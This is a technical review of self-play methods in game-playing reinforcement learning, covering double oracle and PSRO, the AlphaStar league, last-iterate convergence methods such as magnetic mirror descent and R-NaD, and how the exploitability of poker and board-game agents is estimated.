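*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. The algorithm starts with rock and adds paper. In the game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors next. Once it has all three moves, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture, and no response can improve on it.

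The best response supplies the policy missing from the list, and its gain against the current mixture measures how exploitable that mixture is. When this gain reaches zero for both players, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. This must happen eventually, because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies and each iteration before the last adds at least one to the list.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep learning as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO replaces the exact best response with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and fills in the payoff table by simulating games. The rule for weighting the stored policies can also be changed. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the simple self-play loop, equal weights give fictitious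 play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

Lanctot and colleagues noted that a new policy trained only against the equilibrium mixture never learns to handle situations that the mixture doesn't reach. Their weighting rules therefore give every stored policy at least a small probability.

PSRO has to store all its networks and a growing payoff table. With 100 policies per player, the table has 10,000 entries, each estimated from many games. Every new network may also have to relearn the basics of the game. To save time, Lanctot and colleagues built a parallel version that fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, each against slightly outdated copies of the others. Because the best responses are approximate, failing to find an improvement doesn't prove that the mixture is an equilibrium.

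The number of iterations can also be very large. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which two players each pick a whole number below some limit. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The equilibrium is simply for both players to pick the largest number allowed. But the best response to an opponent who plays M is M + 1, so the largest number on the lists rises by at most one per iteration.

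Suppose the players write their numbers as k binary digits, choosing one digit at a time without seeing each other's choices. The game then has 2ᵏ possible numbers, but the length of its description grows only in proportion to k. With 20 digits there are about a million numbers, and double oracle takes about 350,000 iterations on average from random starting numbers. In PSRO, each of those iterations would be a full training run.

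The best responses in this game are unique, so better tie-breaking wouldn't help. For games in which both players see the full state, Zhang and Sandholm's proofs of slow convergence to even an approximate equilibrium assume the worst possible tie-breaking. They report that double oracle usually converges quickly in practice, reaching strong play within tens or hundreds of iterations even in very large games. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of speed, but it doesn't show that slow cases are common. For games written out as a tree, some variants are guaranteed to converge in a number of iterations that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

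### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, combined training against past policies with agents trained specifically to find weaknesses. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that fictitious self-play alone didn't produce strong enough agents.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe a league with three kinds of agent. All start from a network that imitates human games, and frozen copies of them regularly join the league as opponents.

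- Main agents train against each other and against past members of the league. They are the agents meant to play well against everyone.
- Main exploiters train only against the current main agents.
- League exploiters train against all past members, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

A main exploiter is an approximate best response to the current main agent. Other strategies may beat it easily, but that doesn't matter, because its purpose is to expose weaknesses that the main agents can then be trained to fix. Exploiters are periodically reset to the network trained to imitate human play so that they can find new weaknesses.

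Main agents also meet difficult opponents more often. If an agent beats a past opponent with probability x, the program selects that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where p is positive and a larger p gives more weight to hard opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that wins half its games appears 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth. Vinyals and colleagues see this as a step from maximising the average result towards maximising the worst one. Under equal weights, if only one opponent in a league of 900 used a devastating counter-strategy, an agent would face it in about one game in 900, and losing every time would barely lower the agent's average result.

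The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each of the twelve trained on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, and together they produced almost 900 stored players. The final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

No one has proved that a league like this converges to an equilibrium. In a smaller test, adding past opponents to self-play raised an agent's worst win rate against its own earlier versions from 46% to 71%. In the full league, the equilibrium mixture over all stored players put most of its weight on recent ones. This suggests that training wasn't cycling, though the evidence covers only strategies the league had found. The matches against humans were anonymous, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such matches don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be to a repeat opponent. The agents in those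 matches were also single networks, one for each of the game's three factions, rather than a mixture over the league, so the guarantee for averages doesn't apply to them.

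## Making the current policy converge

Averaging turns cycling policies into an equilibrium, but with neural networks the average is awkward to store or compute. Savcı points out that in practice, developers keep the last network. Much of the research on self-play therefore aims at last-iterate convergence, in which the players' current policies approach an equilibrium. Plain gradient learning doesn't have this property, so the learning rule has to change.

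### Two remedies on the payoff xy

If one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it, each plain gradient step of size η moves (x, y) further from the equilibrium at (0, 0).

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, looks ahead before it moves. Both players first take a trial step,

x̃ = x − ηy, ỹ = y + ηx.

They then go back to where they started and take the real step, using the slopes at the trial point:

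x′ = x − ηỹ = (1 − η²)x − ηy,

y′ = y + ηx̃ = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η², which is 0.9901 for η = 0.1. After 100 steps the pair is at 0.61 times its original distance, whereas plain steps would have taken it to 1.64 times that distance. The look-ahead works because the slopes at the trial point have turned slightly inwards.

The other remedy penalises distance from zero. The first player pays an extra αx²/2 and the second an extra αy²/2, which gives

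x′ = (1 − ηα)x − ηy, y′ = (1 − ηα)y + ηx.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, these are exactly the extragradient equations, so the factor is again 0.9901. The pull must be strong enough for the step size. At η = 0.1, the pair spirals outwards for any α below about 0.05.

When the penalty pulls towards a reference point other than the equilibrium, extragradient still finds the equilibrium, but the penalised players don't. If the reference point is x = 0.3 and y = 0, for example, they settle at about x = 0.003 and y = 0.030, a tenth as far from the equilibrium as the reference point. A weaker pull would leave a smaller error but would need smaller steps and more of them.

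### Optimistic updates and forgetting

Extragradient has to evaluate the game twice per step. Optimistic gradient learning avoids this by guessing that the slope will change by as much as it did last time:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η(2y_t − y_{t−1}), y_{t+1} = y_t + η(2x_t − x_{t−1}).

On the payoff xy with a step size of 0.1, this also brings the pair to 0.61 of its original distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps. In two-player zero-sum games generally, the exploitability of the last policy falls in proportion to 1/√T for both methods, and no faster in the worst case.

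Multiplicative weights also has an optimistic version, which counts the most recent payoffs twice. Its current policy converges to an equilibrium, and its regret depends less on the number of actions than the gradient method's does. Researchers long expected to prove that its current policy converges at a speed similar to the gradient method's. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) showed that no such proof exists. The counterexample is a game with two actions per player. The row player pays the column player the amount shown, where δ is a small positive number.

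| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

With δ = 0.01, the row player's equilibrium policy plays top 99.0% of the time, and the column player's plays left 49.5% of the time. If both start from even mixtures, learning goes as follows:

1. The column player moves towards right, which makes top the better row. The row player's share of top then rises past its equilibrium level.
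2. Left is now the better column, but by at most δ per round. The column player needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to move back, and in every one of them the row player's total score for top gets further ahead.
3. Once the column player reaches its equilibrium mixture and passes it, bottom becomes the better row. The row player still plays top almost every time, because cancelling the accumulated lead takes another 1/δ rounds or so. Meanwhile the column player moves well past the equilibrium.

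At the end of the third stage, the exploitability is above a fixed constant, however small δ is. The pair then starts another, smaller loop. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of bottom fell below e⁻⁵⁰, so Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision to follow it.

Optimistic gradient learning avoids this because it keeps no running total. Once the probability of top reaches 1, it can't rise further, so more rounds that favour top have no effect, and the policy starts to change soon after bottom becomes better. The slow convergence affects a family of optimistic methods that add up all past payoffs. For these methods, no bound that depends only on the numbers of actions and rounds can guarantee that the last policy's exploitability goes to zero. The theorem assumes a fixed step size, though Cai and colleagues expect that shrinking the step size over time would make the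 delay worse.

"Forgetful" has no formal definition yet. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) studies a variant of multiplicative weights with a large intermediate step and finds that it avoids the delay in this game but has more regret. The paper acknowledges that this is only one example.

### Limits on the speed of the last policy

In theory, a learner can get the speed of averaging in its current policy. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, the 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues, gives a general conversion. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in private, but in the actual game plays the average of all the policies that this algorithm has produced so far. Let g_t be the payoffs of a player's actions against the opponent's average in round t. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, the payoffs against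 the opponent's newest private policy are

t · g_t − (t − 1) · g_{t−1}.

The player passes these to its private algorithm, which then learns as if the two private policies had met directly. Applied to optimistic multiplicative weights, the conversion makes the exploitability of the policies in play fall in proportion to 1/T, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. The conversion doesn't remove the practical difficulty for deep learning, however, because the policy each player uses is still an average.

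This rate also requires each player to learn what every one of its actions would have earned. Convergence is much slower if players see only their own payoffs from the actions they took. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the players also learn separately and don't see each other's actions, no algorithm can guarantee that the exploitability of the current policies falls faster than t^(−1/4). An algorithm that only has to output a good average can achieve t^(−1/2). Cutting exploitability to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the slower rate, compared with 100 times as many at the faster one.

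The proof uses two games whose payoffs differ by a small amount ε. One player's equilibrium policy is an even mixture in both games, while the other player, the learner, has to work out which game it is in. As long as the opponent plays the even mixture, the learner's two actions earn the same on average in either game, so it cannot tell the games apart from its payoffs. If the opponent deviates from the even mixture by δ, each round gives the learner information proportional to (δε)², and over T rounds it needs T(δε)² to be about 1. With a large, constant δ, it can detect an ε of about T^(−1/2). But the opponent's policy must also converge, so δ has to shrink. If δ and ε both fall as T^(−1/4), the total information stays at about 1, and they cannot both fall faster.

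Strictly, the t^(−1/4) bound applies to the root-mean-square exploitability over possible runs. For the plain average over runs, the bound is t^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues also give methods that match the bound up to logarithmic factors:

- In one of them, both players explore in the same randomly chosen rounds, which become rarer over time, and play their best estimate of the equilibrium in all the others. They need a shared random seed to coordinate, and still have to compute averages.
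- The other adds a penalty for distance from the uniform policy. It needs no averages, but its penalty depends on the total number of rounds, which the players must know in advance.

The 2025 conversion doesn't need a shared seed or a known end point, and achieves a rate of t^(−1/5) with high probability. A 2026 method reaches the t^(−1/4) rate with a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

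The lower bound matters less when one program trains both players, because that program has access to all the actions. Fiegel and colleagues note that players who observe each other's moves could estimate the whole payoff table and recover the t^(−1/2) rate. But in a large game, that table is far too big to estimate.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Deep learning mostly relies on penalties like the pull towards zero. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, developed the idea into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Each player's next policy is the π that maximises

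E[q_t(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

Here the action a is drawn from π, q_t(a) is its expected payoff against the opponent's current policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

- The first term, E[q_t(a)], rewards actions that do well now. On its own it would make the player jump to a best response.
- The second, α KL(π, ρ), penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, called the magnet. The number α, the temperature, sets its strength.
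- The third, (1/η) KL(π, π_t), penalises distance from the current policy. It keeps each update small, and η acts as the step size.

With α = 0, this is ordinary multiplicative weights, which cycles. With a positive α, the solution is

π_{t+1} ∝ [π_t · ρ^(αη) · exp(η q_t)]^(1/(1+αη)),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The outer exponent is slightly less than 1, so the influence of old payoffs fades a little with every update. If α and η are both 0.1, half of it is gone after 70 updates. The magnet thus makes multiplicative weights forget.

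At a fixed point, π_{t+1} equals π_t. Substituting this into the formula and cancelling gives

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) · exp(q(a)/α).

If the magnet is uniform, ρ(a) drops out and the result is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses better actions more often but never rules any out. The step size also cancels, so it affects only how the players reach the equilibrium.

As an example, take matching pennies and let the matching player win 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. At the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads 40% of the time. Solving the fixed-point equations with a uniform magnet gives the following:

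| Temperature α | Heads (matching player, other player) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9%, 39.1% | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 40.9%, 39.3% | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 40.1%, 39.9% | 0.0016 |

In rock-paper-scissors and ordinary matching pennies, the uniform policy is the equilibrium, so a uniform magnet causes no error at any temperature. These games can therefore make the method look better than it is. In Savcı's tests with a fixed magnet and constant temperature, the final NashConv was 0.0000 in both games but 0.12 in random games with ten actions per player.

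Sokota and colleagues prove that each update divides the divergence from the regularized equilibrium by at least 1 + ηα, provided that the step size η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in the table. A lower temperature α therefore also requires smaller steps. With the largest step allowed, cutting α to a tenth makes convergence about a hundred times slower.

One way to reach a Nash equilibrium is to anneal, starting with a high temperature and lowering it gradually. The strong pull early on stops the cycling, and the weaker pull later lets the policies move close to the equilibrium. If the designer knows the total number of rounds T, a constant temperature chosen for that T makes the final exploitability fall almost as fast as 1/T. This guarantees little about the policies before the last round. Cai and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that a player could get a similar guarantee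 by running an averaging method for T − 1 rounds and playing the average in the last round. Lowering the temperature gradually gives a guarantee for every round t, but at the slower rate of t^(−1/4).

The other way is to keep the temperature constant and move the magnet. Sokota and colleagues let it follow the current policy at a distance, through the update

ρ_{t+1} ∝ ρ_t^(1−κ) · π_{t+1}^κ,

where κ is a small number. Once the policy stops moving, the magnet catches up with it and the pull disappears. In small poker and board games with exact payoffs, both the annealed and the moving-magnet versions matched or beat the basic form of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard averaging method for such games. An improved form of that method, CFR+, remained the strongest.

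The theory is less complete for games with several decisions in a row. The proof covers policies written as probabilities of whole sequences of actions, but reinforcement learning updates the action probabilities separately in each information state, using ordinary action values. Sokota and colleagues found that this version converged in their experiments, but they had no proof of convergence. Theorists have since proved that a policy-gradient method can approach a regularized equilibrium through self-play in sequential games with hidden information. Their guarantee is for the best iterate, which means that some policy reached during training is close to the equilibrium, but it may not be the last one.

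### Regularized Nash Dynamics

DeepMind used a magnet that moves in stages to train DeepNash, an agent that reached expert human level in the board game Stratego. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call the method Regularized Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD. It repeats three steps:

1. Change the reward. If a player's policy π chooses action a and the opponent's policy σ chooses b, the player's reward becomes r(a, b) − α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) + α log(σ(b)/ρ′(b)), where ρ and ρ′ are the reference policies of the two players. Each player pays the other for choosing actions more often than its reference does, so the game remains zero-sum.
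2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their policies settle.
3. Make these policies the new references, and start again.

The penalty in the first step, averaged over a player's own actions, is α KL(π, ρ), as in magnetic mirror descent. The second step converges because learning in the changed game steadily reduces the current policies' divergence from the fixed point. In the unchanged game, the corresponding quantity stays constant, so play cycles.

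The fixed point of each round is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the references bias it. This bias shrinks as the references move. If a round ends where it began, the penalty is zero. For policies that use every action, this means each player's actions all earn the same payoff, so the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, using α = 0.2 and references that show heads 99.9% of the time. The first row below gives the fixed point they report, and the other two follow from the same equations.

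| Round | Heads at the fixed point (matching player, other player) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6%, 26.3% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 47.2%, 38.7% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 47.7%, 50.1% | 0.02 |

Perolat and colleagues considered minimising exploitability directly, but that would require estimating a best response throughout training, which is infeasible in Stratego. In DeepNash, a neural network instead learns from the changed rewards for a fixed number of updates, and the result is used as the approximate fixed point. The program then blends gradually from one set of references to the next.

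DeepNash's output layer gives every legal action some probability, so the agent occasionally made obvious mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, DeepNash sets very small probabilities to zero in an extra phase of training and filters out further mistakes during play. The agent that played humans was therefore not simply the last policy of a provably convergent process.

### Moving-average magnets

R-NaD's reference stays fixed for many updates and then changes abruptly. Two papers from 2026 replace it with a moving average of the agent's past versions, which changes a little after each update.

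In Savcı's method, GARIP, an agent in a small matrix game takes an optimistic multiplicative-weights step and then moves its policy a small fraction β of the way towards the average of its past policies. Savcı proves convergence only for starting points close to an equilibrium that uses every action. Convergence from further away is a conjecture, and it fails if β is too large, because the policy and its average become nearly identical too early and NashConv stops falling at around 0.1. The safe range of β shrinks as the game grows. The optimistic step alone solved these same games almost exactly, so moving towards the average only made the results worse there.

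For neural networks, Savcı's main claim is that the settings should keep the magnet from getting too far out of date, because an old magnet pulls the agent back to old, exploitable behaviour. A snapshot replaced every 200 updates is 100 updates old on average but nearly 200 just before it is replaced, whereas a moving average with the same average age is always about 100 updates behind. On the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid, 10 of 40 runs with such a snapshot ended in an exploitable policy, compared with none of the 40 with the moving average. Replacing the snapshot every 100 updates also prevented the failures. Over all the settings that Savcı tried, the two methods' failure rates were 32% and 25%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

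Results on the board games used earlier to test plain self-play show where magnets help. The figures are again the trained opponent's win rates, so lower is better.

| Game | No magnet | Fixed magnet | Snapshot | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

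In Connect Four and Othello, both kinds of moving magnet made the agent much harder to beat. In Animal Shogi, where plain self-play already seemed to converge, every magnet made the agent easier to beat. The plain agent also won 59% of its games against the moving-average one. In Hex nothing helped, probably because the learner was too weak for the game. The moving-average agents also trained against an averaged opponent, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the magnet's effect. Savcı also kept the fixed magnet's strength constant, so that magnet's poor results aren't evidence against annealing.

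Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, compare a moving average with annealed uniform magnets. They train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. After each update, their magnet's network weights move a small fraction τ towards the agent's:

θ_mag ← (1 − τ) θ_mag + τ θ.

The regret theorem doesn't cover averaged weights, but the magnet only has to be a useful reference.

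A uniform magnet pulls the agent towards every action equally, including useless ones. To test whether this matters, Maidment and colleagues added bad options to three small games. In one version, players could forfeit at any time, for a payoff worse than any ordinary loss. In another, they had to walk to a particular square on a grid to make each move, and forfeited if they didn't arrive in time, so most sequences of steps were useless. The table gives average exploitability over 24 runs, using the better of two annealing schedules for the uniform magnet. Biased rock-paper-scissors has unequal payoffs, and Goofspiel is a bidding game with cards.

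| Game | Uniform magnet | Moving average: last policy | Moving average: magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| The same, with forfeits | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| The same, with walking | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel, with walking | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker, with walking | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

In the original biased rock-paper-scissors, the moving average did not do significantly better than the uniform magnet. It did better in the other eight games, including ordinary Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, and the largest gains came in games with many useless options. In the walking version of rock-paper-scissors, a strong uniform magnet kept the agent forfeiting. By the time the pull was weak enough for the agent to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to make the agent mix its moves, and the agent settled on playing one move almost all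 the time. The moving average stopped favouring forfeits once the agent stopped forfeiting, and its pull stayed at full strength.

The magnet was often less exploitable than the last policy, so averaging still has some benefit even in a method designed to avoid it. Maidment and colleagues did not test R-NaD's snapshots, so their results don't show whether a moving average is better than a magnet that moves in jumps. They also tried 700 settings for each method and kept the ones with the lowest final exploitability, which was possible because they could calculate exploitability exactly in these games.

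## Estimating exploitability in games too large to solve

In small games, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. Most games of interest are too large for that, so they build an opponent to exploit the frozen policy and report how much the opponent wins. The opponent may miss weaknesses, so its winnings give only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

### Walking the game tree

An exact calculation of exploitability requires the rules of the game and the frozen policy's action probabilities in every information state. It works backwards through the tree of the responder's information states.

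1. Where the game ends, multiply the payoff in each position that the responder might be in by its reach probability, which is the probability that chance and the frozen policy lead there. Add up the products.
2. At the responder's own decisions, take the action with the highest value.
3. At chance events and the opponent's decisions, add up the values of the branches.

The value at the root is what a best response earns from that seat. Exploitability is the average of this value over both seats.

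The responder must choose one action for a whole information state, because it can't see which position it is in. In the simplified poker hand from earlier, a call wins 2 chips against a bluff and loses 1 against a strong hand. Suppose strong and worthless hands are equally likely, and the bettor bets with every strong hand and half of the worthless ones. Strong bets then have a reach probability of 0.5 and bluffs 0.25, so calling is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as folding. A responder that chose separately in each position would call only the bluffs and gain 0.5 chips per hand. The calculation would then wrongly show a serious weakness in an equilibrium policy, because the responder could only make that gain by seeing the bettor's cards.

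The full walk visits every position once. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ positions, so the walk would take about ten years at three billion positions per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made the calculation feasible by walking a much smaller tree of public states. A public state contains only what both players know: in poker, the bets and the face-up cards.

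In a public state, each player could hold any of up to 1,326 two-card hands. The walk passes down a list of reach probabilities, one for each hand the opponent might hold, and returns a list of values, one for each of the responder's hands. The responder still picks the best action separately for each of its hands, so the answer doesn't change. The calculation is faster because it looks up the opponent's policy once per public state and reuses the result for all of the responder's hands. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change alone made it about 110 times faster.

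Johanson and colleagues also sped up the comparison of hands at the end of the game. Comparing n hands with n others takes n² steps, but a hand's value depends only on the total probability of the opposing hands that it beats, ties with or loses to. If the hands are sorted by strength, one pass through the list can update these totals, with a correction for hands that share a card. This made the evaluation 7.7 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as the same and running separate parts of the tree in parallel saved more time. In total, they spent ten processor-years evaluating more than three dozen poker strategies.

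Exact calculation is now also possible for neural-network policies in games with up to 27 million information states. No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and is still far too large for this.

### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), an attacker for no-limit hold'em that takes little compute. LBR plays hands against the frozen bot and chooses each action as it goes, rather than working out a full policy in advance. It needs the bot's action probabilities for every hand the bot might hold in the current public state.

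LBR begins by treating every hand the bot could hold, given LBR's own cards, as equally likely. After each of the bot's actions, it computes the exact updated probabilities by multiplying each hand's probability by the probability that the bot would take that action with that hand, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

To choose its own action, LBR assumes that nobody will bet again after it. Suppose the pot holds P chips, LBR has no bet to match, and it is considering a bet of a chips. If the bot would fold with probability f, and LBR would win with probability w when the bot doesn't fold, the bet is worth

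f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a].

With 10 chips in the pot, a bet of 10, f = 0.4 and w = 0.45, betting is worth 6.1 chips. If LBR's overall chance of winning is 55%, checking is worth 5.5 chips, so LBR bets.

The computation LBR needs depends on the bot. Testing n bet sizes takes up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as playing an ordinary hand, but only about n + 1 times as much if the bot computes its play for all possible private cards at once. In the experiments, a batch of 1,000 hands with 56 betting options took up to eight hours.

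Lisý and Bowling tested bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including those that placed second and third in 2016. The bots approximated an equilibrium of a simplified game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. The table gives LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. In the last two rows, LBR only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

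| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 options, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 options, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Each of these bots would therefore lose at least four times that much against the opponent that best exploits it, although less than 24 thousandths separated the top three bots in the 2016 competition. Most of the weakness came from grouping hands together, since LBR won heavily even when it used only bet sizes that the bots were almost certainly designed to handle.

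The table also shows how much the result depends on the attacker. With 56 options in every round, LBR won less from both Hyperborean bots than it did with only fold and call. A true best response never does worse with more options, but LBR looks just one action ahead. It therefore bets too early, and either makes the bot fold or commits its own chips before learning much about the bot's hand. Making it wait to bet raised its winnings from Hyperborean 2013 eightfold.

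LBR can miss a weakness completely. Lisý and Bowling built another bot that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. When LBR had the same four actions, it lost 536, while an exact best response under the same restriction won 90. Once LBR could use all 56 options in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

### Learning a best response

LBR's assumption about future bets makes sense only in poker. *Approximate exploitability* replaces it with a neural network and a search that work in many two-player zero-sum games. The method, approximate best response (ABR), needs a simulator of the game and the frozen policy's action probabilities. At each decision, it repeats the following steps, 800 times in the hidden-information experiments:

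1. Draw the opponent's hidden information from the exact probabilities implied by its play so far.
2. Play forward from that position, with the opponent following the frozen policy, until the game ends or reaches a position that is new to the search. In a new position, the network estimates the value.
3. Add the result to a running average for each action in the responder's information state.

ABR then chooses among actions according to how often the search tried each one. The network trains on these choices and on the final results of games, which improves later searches. Because the search keeps its averages for each information state, ABR can't tailor its action to the hidden cards it sampled.

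In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the neural-network version recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact NashConv. It took 150 seconds in Leduc poker, where the exact calculation took 30 microseconds. In Texas hold'em, ABR found 99% of the weakness of a player who acts at random, compared with 65% for LBR. Against a player who always calls, LBR found 99% and ABR only 69%, because LBR's assumption exactly matches how that opponent plays.

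The chess and Go experiments each ran for a day, using 64 of Google's specialised chips to play games and another four for learning. In chess, ABR beat an agent trained for 50,000 updates but found no way to beat the same agent after 100,000 or more. *Approximate exploitability* attributes this to a lack of signal, since an attacker that never wins can't learn which moves bring it closer to winning. The agent was not especially strong. Even with search, it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so ABR's failure is better evidence of the attacker's weakness than of the agent's strength. In Go, ABR found a way to win by exploiting how the software scores finished games.

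ABR also has to list every possibility for the opponent's hidden information and its probability. This is manageable with 1,326 two-card poker hands but not in games like Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces.

For deterministic agents in games like chess, the amount of training an attacker needs can be more informative than exploitability. A strong program with a single losing line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time, but the losing line takes much longer to find.

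### Weak attackers and sound policies

If an attacker wins a lot against a policy, the policy is exploitable. A low score could mean either that the policy is sound or that the attacker is weak, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Solly, an agent for the bidding and bluffing game Liar's Poker, shows what such a measurement can establish. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues trained it by self-play with R-NaD in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025). In the three-player version, each player holds three digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. The final bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each opponent 1 unit if it is not.

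To attack Solly, Dewey and colleagues froze it in two seats and trained a deep Q-network, a neural-network form of Q-learning, in the third. They trained a separate attacker for each seat, each for a million steps. This method requires only games against Solly, not search or access to Solly's probabilities. Against a version of Solly from early in training, the attackers won about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2. Against later versions, they won about 0.25.

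Since the attackers had the same budget each time, the drop is good evidence that Solly became harder for this kind of attacker to exploit. The best possible attacker might still win more than 0.25, and Dewey and colleagues call the figure a lower bound. They report that a network with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so network size probably wasn't the limit, but a longer run, better exploration or a different algorithm might find a stronger attack. In a three-player game, even a true value of zero would mean only that no player gains by deviating alone from three copies of Solly. Solly could still lose to two opponents who both play other strategies.

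*NashDreamer* trains ten attackers against each policy from each seat, which reduces the risk that one poor training run makes a policy look safe. Each attacker trains with PPO for 3,000 gradient steps and then plays 100,000 games against the policy. The main results add the gains of the best attacker in each seat to get an approximate NashConv. An appendix uses the mean of the ten instead. The table compares R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent (MMD) with versions that also train on games generated by NashDreamer's learned model. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

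| Game | Training method | Best of ten attackers | Mean of ten attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | R-NaD | 0.356 | 0.279 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | R-NaD with NashDreamer | 0.168 | 0.093 |
| Battleship, 5 × 5 | R-NaD | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| Battleship, 5 × 5 | R-NaD with NashDreamer | 1.169 | 0.912 |
| Battleship, 5 × 5 | MMD | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| Battleship, 5 × 5 | MMD with NashDreamer | 0.817 | 0.612 |

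The best attacker gives the tighter bound. In Battleship it won about 0.2 more than the mean, so a single attacker per seat could easily have missed much of the weakness, and an eleventh or twelfth might have found more. In each game, the same method scores lowest in both columns, but the two R-NaD versions swap places in Battleship, where they differ by little compared with the variation between training runs.

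*NashDreamer* also includes a check for failed attacks. A policy is a legal reply to its own play, so a best response must earn at least as much as the policy earns against itself. If an attacker earns less, its training fell short. The 0.093 in the table failed this check because, on two of the ten training runs, the attackers' mean winnings were below what the policy would have earned in their place. The best-of-ten figures all passed. However, an attacker that passes can still be far from a best response.

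Using the same budget for every policy makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't guarantee the right ranking. A policy with one large weakness that is hard to find can score better than a policy with several small, obvious ones.

### Why win rates against a pool are not enough

Playing a policy against a pool of existing agents takes less compute than training attackers. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), a collection of ten hidden-information games, uses exploitability as the metric only for Kuhn and Leduc poker, and win rates or chips per hand for the other eight games.

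The betting example shows what these scores can hide. The table gives the bettor's average winnings, including the chip already in the pot, against opponents who call 0%, 20% and 40% of bets.

| Bettor's policy | Calls 0% | Calls 20% | Calls 40% | Pool average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs with every worthless hand | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Bluffs with half of them | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
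| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

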